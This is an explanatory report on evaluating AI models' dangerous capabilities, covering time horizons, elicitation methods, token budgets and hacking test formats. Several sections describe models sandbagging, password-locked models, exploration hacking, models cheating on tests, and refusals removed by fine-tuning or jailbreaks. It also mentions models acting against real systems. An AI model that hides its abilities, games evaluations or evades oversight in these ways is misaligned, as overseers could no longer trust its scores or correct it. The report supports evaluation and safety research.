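A task's difficulty for an AI system doesn't rise evenly with the time the task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets a safety buffer in hours should check how much extra ability those hours represent.

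The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Capability thresholds usually depend on a single horizon estimate, which is therefore much less reliable than the trend.

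Most of METR's earlier tasks were also neater than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to calculate that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 and 16 minutes, respectively. He calculates that the horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 41 and 33 times longer. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

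The gap is smaller at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This lower standard is the relevant one for many attacks, because a criminal who can try again doesn't need 80% reliability. Hackers also usually know at once whether they have broken into a machine, which makes their work more like METR's neat tasks. Naam's comparison is more reassuring about harms that depend on long projects with little feedback, such as developing a new biological weapon.

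### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the model has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 95% per step, it completes the whole attack with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 72%.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Number of steps the model completes about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 |
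| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 98% | 52% | 34 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |

Cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1% lets a model complete a chain about five times as long. Short tests are bad at detecting this improvement. On 50 single-step tasks, a model with 95% reliability would make two or three mistakes on average, and one with 99% would usually make one or none. Their scores would look almost the same, although the second model is nearly four times as likely to complete the attack.

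In practice, steps are not independent. A model that lacks a skill will fail wherever it needs that skill. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it found that the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A mistake can also affect later steps, for instance by setting off an alarm that makes the defenders change their passwords. But a capable model may notice an error and go back, or find another route.

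OpenAI's figures fit this picture. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. OpenAI reports 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The longer tasks may have included a different mix of work, so the comparison between task lengths is only suggestive.

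Such differences can change the estimated danger in either direction. If a model succeeds at 99% of steps on half of all networks and at 91% on the other half, it averages 95%. Its chance of completing a 32-step attack on a random network is then about 39%, twice the 19% that the simple calculation gives. But repeated attempts help it less. Ten independent tries at 19% would succeed at least once 88% of the time, while ten tries on one of these networks would do so only about 70% of the time, because a hard network is hard on every try. Evaluators therefore need to test at least some complete attacks, because multiplying the scores for separate steps doesn't give a reliable answer. They also need to record how far the model gets, since pass-or-fail scores may stay at zero long after models have begun to improve.

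### Dividing effort between current and future dangers

Evaluators who spend everything on tests suited to today's models will be short of harder ones later. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this choice. They put all dangers on a single scale of severity. An AI system's true level on that scale is y_t, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any of their tests detects. The function r(u) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level u. If y* is the threshold that matters, the chance that the evaluators notice that a system has passed it is

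1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t.

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level affect the evaluators' chance of noticing that the system has crossed the threshold. Suppose the sensitivity of these tests, r, is 1 throughout that range. The evaluators then have a 39% chance of noticing when the system is half a unit past the threshold, 63% at one unit and 95% at three. Doubling the sensitivity halves the distance needed for the same chance. The chance is zero at the moment of crossing, so some delay is unavoidable. If nobody has built tests above the threshold, r is zero there and the evaluators never notice.

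Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests close to the current frontier with tests for more severe dangers. Tests near the frontier let evaluators update their estimate of the danger as systems improve, while tests for more severe dangers limit the delay in discovering that a system has crossed a threshold. They warn that uncertainty about how abilities will develop and competition between AI companies can keep evaluators from building up enough tests or keep companies from acting on good ones.

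This result is theoretical, and evaluators would struggle to estimate r for real tests. The model also assumes that a system always fails tests above its true level, so a pass proves the corresponding danger. Righetti argues that passes on existing biology tests don't prove this. There is still a good case for investing early in severe tests, but it applies to tests like his laboratory trial, which sceptics might accept as proof. Such trials take the longest to prepare, so a developer would have to start while its models were still failing the easier tests.

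## How do evaluators get a model's best performance?

A model can fail a well-chosen task because a bug cut off its instructions, or because it stopped with most of its budget unused. Such failures are poor evidence of what an attacker could get the model to do, so evaluators try to fix the causes before reporting a score.

### Why not test the model as shipped?

In an example elicitation procedure published in 2024, METR gave three reasons for seeking a model's best performance. Attackers may be able to change the model if the developer publishes its files, someone steals them or an employee misuses them. Even if the files are secure, users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools that the developer never thought of. A developer could also adjust a model so that it fails the tasks in a test but keeps most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do if outside evaluators actively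 try to raise the score.

Performance also tends to rise after release, as people build better tools. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation produced the same improvement as using five to twenty times more training compute.

How far evaluators should go in eliciting a model's abilities depends on the attacker. UK AISI considers how skilled attackers are at elicitation, whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing power they have. The gang that wants to attack a hospital could download a scaffold and pay for long runs, but it probably couldn't retrain a model. An intelligence service with stolen files could do all three.

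### Refusals, prompts and scaffolds

The simplest step for a developer is to test a *helpful-only model*, a version trained not to refuse. METR expects a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to remove refusals, so a refusal is not evidence that a model lacks an ability. Testing a helpful-only model is essential if attackers might have the model's files, since they could do the same training. It is also useful if the model stays on the company's servers, because jailbreaks sometimes work and the developer needs to know what the model could do without its safeguards. Outside evaluators without a helpful-only version may have to rely on jailbreaks.

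Next, evaluators can improve the prompt by asking the model to reason step by step, divide the task into parts or check its answer before submitting it. Any attacker can do this, so evaluators can justify it under every misuse threat model.

Evaluators who keep adjusting a prompt may end up with one that works only on their own test questions. To prevent this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators explore two to five tasks by hand, use 70% to 80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings, and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

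When tasks are scarce, this split leaves too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. METR's earlier suite had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, and a quarter of those is about eight. On eight tasks, a model with a true success rate of 40% would score zero about 2% of the time and often score 25% or 50%.

After improving the prompts, evaluators improve the tools and the scaffold. This step is relevant even to fairly unskilled criminals, because they can use a good scaffold if someone else has published one.

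In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. One used a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another had the model write a full plan before acting, and the third gave the roles of planner, actor and reviewer to separate instances of the model. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, or by 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures instead of excluded. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points.

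Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but among the Anthropic models, Opus gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks. However, the simple loop used a different browsing tool and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so some of the 28-point gain may reflect the tool, or planning that Opus would have done itself with reasoning on. The three-role scaffold beat the simple loop for the Anthropic models but not for the others, which is a good reason to try several scaffolds on each model.

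A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always improve performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither commercial coding product outperformed METR's default scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

### How long should the model be allowed to work?

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model can read and write in a run. This limit can greatly affect the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14.

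Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest ones first. UK AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on tasks that take an hour. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

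Even attackers with little money can afford large token budgets. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Ten runs at the higher limit would cost the hospital gang about $100. Evaluators pay much more in total because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

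More tokens don't help on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Tokens per run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
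| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

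The small gains in software partly reflect the large token budgets that evaluators already use there. When UK AISI started from a smaller budget of 1 million tokens and raised it to 10 million, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing even though the usual budget is tiny. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

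Results differ within cybersecurity too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model gained almost nothing on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, from a much larger token budget. The model may have used the extra tokens unproductively. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised success on Cybench unevenly but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work.

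Evaluators therefore can't use one token limit for every model and task. They can plot the score against the number of tokens and raise the limit until the curve flattens. If the score is still rising at the highest limit tested, it is only a lower bound on the model's best performance. On UK AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models also tend to gain more from high limits, so a developer that keeps its old limit may miss part of the improvement from one model to the next.

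### When do repeated attempts count?

The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a p = 0.1 chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k = 10 attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Evaluators can therefore report a success rate of 10% or 65% for the same model, depending on whether they allow it one attempt or ten.

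The formula applies to one task at a time. If evaluators apply it to an average over easy and hard tasks, they overstate how much repeated attempts help, as in the earlier example of easy and hard networks.

Many attempts are realistic when attackers can work out of sight and recognise success. An attacker who wants to break into a program can install a copy at home and let the model attack it a thousand times. On a live hospital network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out. Otherwise, the attacker can try again. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. If every failure exposes the attacker, the chance is 10%. Evaluators should therefore allow many attempts at steps that an attacker can rehearse and few at steps that have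 to work the first time. A model scheming against its developer may also get only one try, if a failure would lead the developer to investigate it.

Attackers also have to know which attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers in the same run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25 percentage points to their scores when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9 when they didn't. Similarly, a novice who asks for ten laboratory procedures and can't tell which one is sound will gain less than pass@10 suggests.

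Evaluators still have a reason to look at pass@10 when the attacker has only one try, because an occasional success may be an early sign of what better elicitation could achieve reliably. Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. It expected that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved to a much higher one.

### Training the model for the task

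Fine-tuning on similar tasks takes the most work. To test for the hospital attack, a developer could train the model on dozens of other practice networks and test it on one it has never seen, since a model trained on the test itself could just repeat the solution.

This effort is clearly justified if the developer plans to publish the model's files or thinks a state could steal them. It is also justified if customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service. It would overstate the danger from amateurs who have only a chat window. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommended practices, includes general training in following instructions and using tools, and possibly training in the dangerous skill. METR treats the general training as a minimum.

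### How much has weak elicitation hidden?

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects several cases in which published scores were far below what the model could do. Stein-Perlman chose these cases as examples of bad practice, and they all involve old models, so they don't show how large the gap usually is.

In the most extreme case, other researchers repeated a set of Meta's cyber tests and the score rose from 5% to 100%. These figures match Project Naptime, the retest of GPT-4 Turbo mentioned earlier. If this is the same case, both tests used GPT-4 Turbo, and part of the rise came from repeated attempts rather than better tools. According to Stein-Perlman, the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta was wrong to treat its own tests as proof of that.

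The second case involves RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On some of these tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the earlier Sonnet 3.6. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allows that there may have been a good reason for the difference. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the apparent improvement from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7. A reader who saw only Anthropic's scores would have learned little about how close either model was to a threshold.

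Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt by the model. It later recalculated the score using several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is more relevant if a researcher can run the model several times and easily pick out the best result, as is often possible in AI research.

### METR's procedure for deciding when to stop

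Evaluators could keep improving prompts and scaffolds indefinitely. METR's 2024 procedure includes a rule for when to stop, based on why the model is still failing.

They begin by dividing the tasks into a development set, which they can use freely, and a test set. They run the best available version of the model on the development set, read the transcripts and sort the failures into three types:

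- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model might refuse, assume that a human will finish the job, or submit an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left. Software bugs also belong here.
- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- A *tradeoff* is easy to fix on one task, but the fix could do harm on others. A model might check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for example, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes elsewhere.

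Evaluators fix every spurious failure on the development set and make a serious attempt to reduce the other two types of failure. They can stop once they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the five most important if new ones keep appearing.

Then they run the test set. If the model refuses to open the hospital's patient database, they can remove the refusal and rerun the task, correct that step and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. If it misunderstands how the network checks passwords, they count the run as a failure. They can correct tradeoffs during the test, or try to fix them on the development set and accept any failures that remain.

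Counting a spurious failure as a success is the riskiest of these options, because a model that gets past a refusal may still fail at the next step. METR acknowledges that evaluators who mislabel real failures as spurious will overestimate the model's abilities. Rerunning the task avoids most of this problem.

An outside reviewer can then read the transcripts and check that every failure in the final score has an explanation and belongs to a permitted type. METR also lists warning signs. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and a much better score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators tuned the model too closely to the tasks they could see. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may mean that its instructions are ambiguous or that the software sometimes crashes. METR regards a lower total after evaluators exclude or repeat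 some runs as evidence of gaming, since those corrections are supposed to remove unfair failures.

Evaluators should also try the procedure on a well-known model to see whether the result is reasonable. To detect sandbagging, METR suggests an optional check with a model trained to hide its abilities.

Finally, the evaluators write a report and sign two statements: that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover later improvements. For the first statement, they have to vouch only that no known method would predictably work very well, because METR accepts that a team trying 100 different strategies might find one that does. Ideally, a second team would later test this claim by trying to beat the score.

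When METR published this procedure, it had not yet used it in a full evaluation or tested whether the three types of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Resources* estimates that a small, experienced team could achieve this level of elicitation within a month.

### What evaluators do now

According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks improving the scaffolds for two models in its original time-horizon study, used lighter elicitation for the others, and treated its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. By February 2026, METR was relying on two default scaffolds, which it compared with Claude Code and Codex.

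Standard scaffolds make it easier to compare models, but the comparison can be unfair if a scaffold suits one model better than another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science resolves this by separating how evaluators score an answer from how they obtain it. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, such as when a company wants to know whether its model is dangerous.

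UK AISI has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. It tells researchers to:

- establish a baseline, so that they can see how much a new technique adds;
- decide what kind of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot;
- keep test material from leaking into the data they use for tuning;
- find and fix glaring failures, and make sure that the model uses its tools properly;
- try all the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning;
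- report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The checklist overlaps substantially with METR's procedure, but UK AISI's summary of the checklist gives no rule for when to stop. The summary describes norms for the more intuitive parts of the work, such as writing a good prompt, as still developing.

Both approaches involve reading transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that evaluators can't tell from a pass rate alone whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra hour of work would help. Evaluators with too many transcripts to read can have another model search them for refusals and cheating, and the Network advises checking a sample of that model's judgments against human ones.

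The Network also warns that evaluators may unknowingly test a degraded version of a model. Companies that host the same model can run it with different settings, such as lower numerical precision or a shorter limit on how much text it can take in. Evaluators can catch many of these problems by first running a few tasks and comparing the results with the developer's published scores.

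## How can one tell whether a model could have done better?

If a model fails every run on the practice hospital network, its score is zero whether it lacks the ability, has poor tools or is sandbagging. Evaluators need other evidence to tell these cases apart.

Evaluators can find poor elicitation by reading transcripts. When METR reviewed failed runs by GPT-4o, it attributed 45% of the failures to real limits of the model and 51% to spurious causes that looked easy to fix. Transcripts are less useful for finding sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose may make mistakes that look unintentional.

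### What an attacker could do and what the model might do

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* estimates the most that a person could get out of a model. The testers stand in for attackers, so the developer needs evidence that the testers are at least as skilled and well equipped. The paper gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to misuse a model.

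Such a comparison is valid only for the tools that exist at the time. When someone publishes a better scaffold, the developer has to repeat the test.

*Generalization-bounding elicitation* estimates how dangerous the model itself might be if conditions in real use bring out behaviour that the test did not. Testers who are more skilled than the attackers can still underestimate this danger, because the model may hold back during the test. Redwood Research describes two ways for a developer to argue that the model has not held back.

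One way to tell is to prompt a helpful-only model and argue that neither reluctance to do harm nor sandbagging is still lowering its scores. A general reluctance to do harm would show up in many tasks, so helpful-only training would probably remove it. Sandbagging might survive that training if the model limited it to a few important tests, so the developer needs separate evidence that it is unlikely. This could be scores that fit the trend of earlier models, an absence of odd failures on easy tasks, or signs that the model can't work out how to sandbag.

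Redwood Research thinks that if a sandbagging model underperformed on only a few tasks, the gap would look strange, and if it underperformed on many, engineers trying to improve the model would probably train the behaviour away. This argument is good when applied to programming, where developers know roughly what to expect, but weaker for abilities with no track record, such as deceiving a monitor.

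The claim that models can't work out how to sandbag has also become harder to defend. Redwood Research judged that the models then available could barely reason about this kind of deception. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments in which models behaved differently when tested and adjusted their performance to resemble a weaker system's.

The other way is to train the model on the dangerous task. The developer then has to show that a model that would sandbag in the test would also sandbag in training, that sandbagging would lower its training score, and that training would correct it. The first condition can fail if there are few tasks. Suppose the developer has ten tasks and trains the model on five. If the model sandbags only on secret cooperation with another AI, and that task is among the other five, training never corrects the sandbagging.

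Training also requires someone to know what good performance looks like. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Training the agents to imitate people might therefore make them worse. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people may be unable to provide training examples for some of a model's abilities, such as finding a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered.

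### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers can test elicitation on models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained small language models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured what each model could do with the password, then tried to reach the same score without it.

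Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full answer gives the model more information than a single letter. Demonstrations in one subject usually recovered performance in other locked subjects too.

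The demonstrations had to be good. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed that model but often stayed well below their hidden level, no matter how many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Evaluators who have no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the correct ones. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and criticising code. It did badly on maths when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer.

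One version of the method used 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64. If 1% of attempts are correct, a round contains about six correct answers, but if only one in 10,000 is correct, there is a 6% chance that a round contains any. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning failed on some models trained to resist it, while fine-tuning on good examples recovered the ability.

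*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also studied password-locked models. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, it compared prompts containing worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on demonstrations, and found that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

### Can evaluators tell sandbaggers from honest models?

These experiments tested whether elicitation could recover an ability the researchers knew the model had. A real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues, in a project led by UK AISI, reproduced this uncertainty in a game between two teams. One team prepared five models, two password-locked and three honest. It also gave some models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to make detection harder. The other team had to find the sandbaggers, and could compare each model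 with a weaker one it knew was honest.

The detecting team first had 160 person-hours to work without training the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used *probes*, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was, after each phase, that a model was sandbagging on at least one test.

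| Model | True behaviour | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. It probably exaggerated its confidence, since the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model. Even so, it made serious mistakes, including recommending Cedar after the first phase as the only model fit to deploy.

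Yew was a copy of the honest comparison model, padded to look larger. The team found Yew's failures suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. This is a problem for developers who check for odd failures to rule out sandbagging, because they need to know how well the model should do.

Prompting also misled the team, because some prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised honest models' scores as much as Cedar's or more. The probes did point to Cedar, but harmless quirks also set them off, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

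In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration of a test. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The team had no time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Oak's password had raised that score by only 13 points, so the demonstration probably did more than recover a hidden ability. This is clear in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Training also raised Baobab's score on a science exam by 10 points, although Baobab was honest, and the team continued to believe it was sandbagging.

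Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than detecting it. Removal may be enough for a developer choosing safeguards. The developer can train the model on correct examples of the test and base the decision on the higher score, though this may overstate the model's original ability. Detection still matters because deliberate underperformance would be a serious finding in itself and could be evidence of scheming.

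Examples helped reliably only when they came from the right task. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but demonstrations from other tasks barely changed Oak's. Training against refusals helped neither model, although it had worked in earlier studies, which often used training material closer to the test. For the hospital attack, evaluators would therefore want a demonstration of a successful attack on a similar network. They can produce one for a practice network, but for an open-ended research project they may have no correct answer to show.

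### Would a real sandbagger respond in the same way?

Every model in these experiments underperformed because researchers had trained it to. A model that sandbags by its own choice might have to decide when and how to fail, and evaluators could catch it if it did so in reasoning they can read. But it might also recognise the training examples, do well on them to avoid further correction, and still underperform in the real test.

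There are other reasons to expect real cases to be harder. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In the UK AISI game, both sandbaggers came from the same original model. The project included only ten models, counting a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often any method would catch a sandbagger.

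Redwood Research argues that the artificial models need not closely resemble a real sandbagger if elicitation works against many kinds of underperformance. So far, the evidence supports this for fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the same task. The success of prompting, training on other tasks and reinforcement learning depended much more on how the ability was hidden. Researchers can also only run such an experiment with an ability they already know how to elicit, because otherwise they have no true score to compare with.

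### How large should the safety buffer be?

One way to choose a safety buffer is to look at how much elicitation has raised scores in the past.

METR (2024) measured such gains for GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. Before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the model succeeded on 5%. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step, which brought the score to 38%. The last gain was not statistically significant.

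Suppose a company has already trained its model to follow instructions and use tools, and thinks the model would be dangerous if it succeeded on 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If later elicitation adds 8 points, as it did in METR's work, the company should act when the model scores 42%. But METR's scores of 30% and 38% each have a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the true gain could be almost 17 points. A cautious company would then act at about 33%.

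These figures depend on the model and the tasks. METR warns that it chose tasks on which this generation of models was likely to show differences, which may have inflated the gains. But it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, and full access might have produced larger gains.

Gains in percentage points are also hard to carry over from one test to another. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel instead express a gain as the extra training compute that would produce the same improvement, though they caution that their work contains much guesswork. UK AISI cites a range of five to twenty times, so a developer using the upper end would ask whether a model trained with twenty times the compute would be dangerous.

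Both methods assume that future gains will resemble past ones. If better tools raised the score of the model in the example from 5% to 71%, a jump like Project Naptime's, the model would pass the danger level. Before the jump, its score would have been far below the 33% at which the company planned to act. A 66-point buffer would be impractical because the company would have to act at a score below zero. After such a jump, the company has to retest quickly and be able to restrict the model.

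### Time and access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often have less time and fewer tools than the developer. METR apparently had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024. It found that the models did no better than the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently set an upper bound on their abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' testing institutes, likewise described their joint findings on the later o1 model as preliminary.

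More time would have helped METR, but evaluators also need the right kind of access. The method that worked best in the hidden-ability experiments requires permission to train the model. An evaluator with only the access customers get has little advantage over an attacker.

METR has tried to account for capabilities that its tests fail to elicit. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used the trend in time horizons and its experience with earlier systems to estimate the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months. It then asked whether that would be enough to cause the harms it was worried about. This allows for some progress in elicitation, but a sudden jump could still break the trend. METR added that a convincing assessment of whether a model could sabotage its developer might require much closer cooperation with the company.

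Access still varied in 2026. METR's November study of AI research ability used public models, but its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work concerned an internal model, which suggests that METR had information the public did not.

Cheating during a test can make it unclear whether a model could have done better. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The higher figure is far outside the range in which METR considers its tests reliable. The lower one may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. To find out, evaluators would have to remove the opportunity to cheat and run those tasks again.

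## What should an evaluation of hacking ability measure?

To find out whether its model could help the hospital gang, a developer can quiz the model on network security, set it hacking puzzles, give it real software to break into, or build a mock hospital network for it to attack. The more realistic tests cover more of what the gang would have to do, but they take longer to build and run. They can also do harm, as several organisations learned in the summer of 2026 when models under test acted against real systems and people.

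### From quiz questions to simulated networks

Evaluators mainly use five formats.

| Format | What happens in the test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model answers questions about attack techniques | Whether the model can act on what it knows |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | The model breaks into a small prepared target to find a hidden piece of text, the flag | Most of the attack before and after the break-in |
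| Flaws in real software | The model finds unknown flaws, or writes code that exploits known ones | Getting through a network and reaching a goal there |
| Cyber ranges | The model carries out a multi-step attack on a simulated network | Usually the defenders |
| Uplift studies | People try hacking tasks with and without the model | What the model could do on its own |

Knowledge questions are easy to mark. But Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, point out that it is hard to write questions that both reflect real attacks and require more than recall.

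Capture-the-flag puzzles, the most common format, at least require the model to do something, but they quickly stopped being informative. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal set because it was saturated, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

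OpenAI's evaluations now rely more on real software. ExploitBench, for example, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the developers' fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns credit for partial progress. ExploitGym has 869 similar challenges but gives no partial credit.

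When a test uses known flaws, a model may succeed by remembering them. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take over the program. This is a success in the sense that an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but it doesn't show that the model could break into up-to-date software, whose known flaws the developers have already fixed. OpenAI therefore built a version that contains only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

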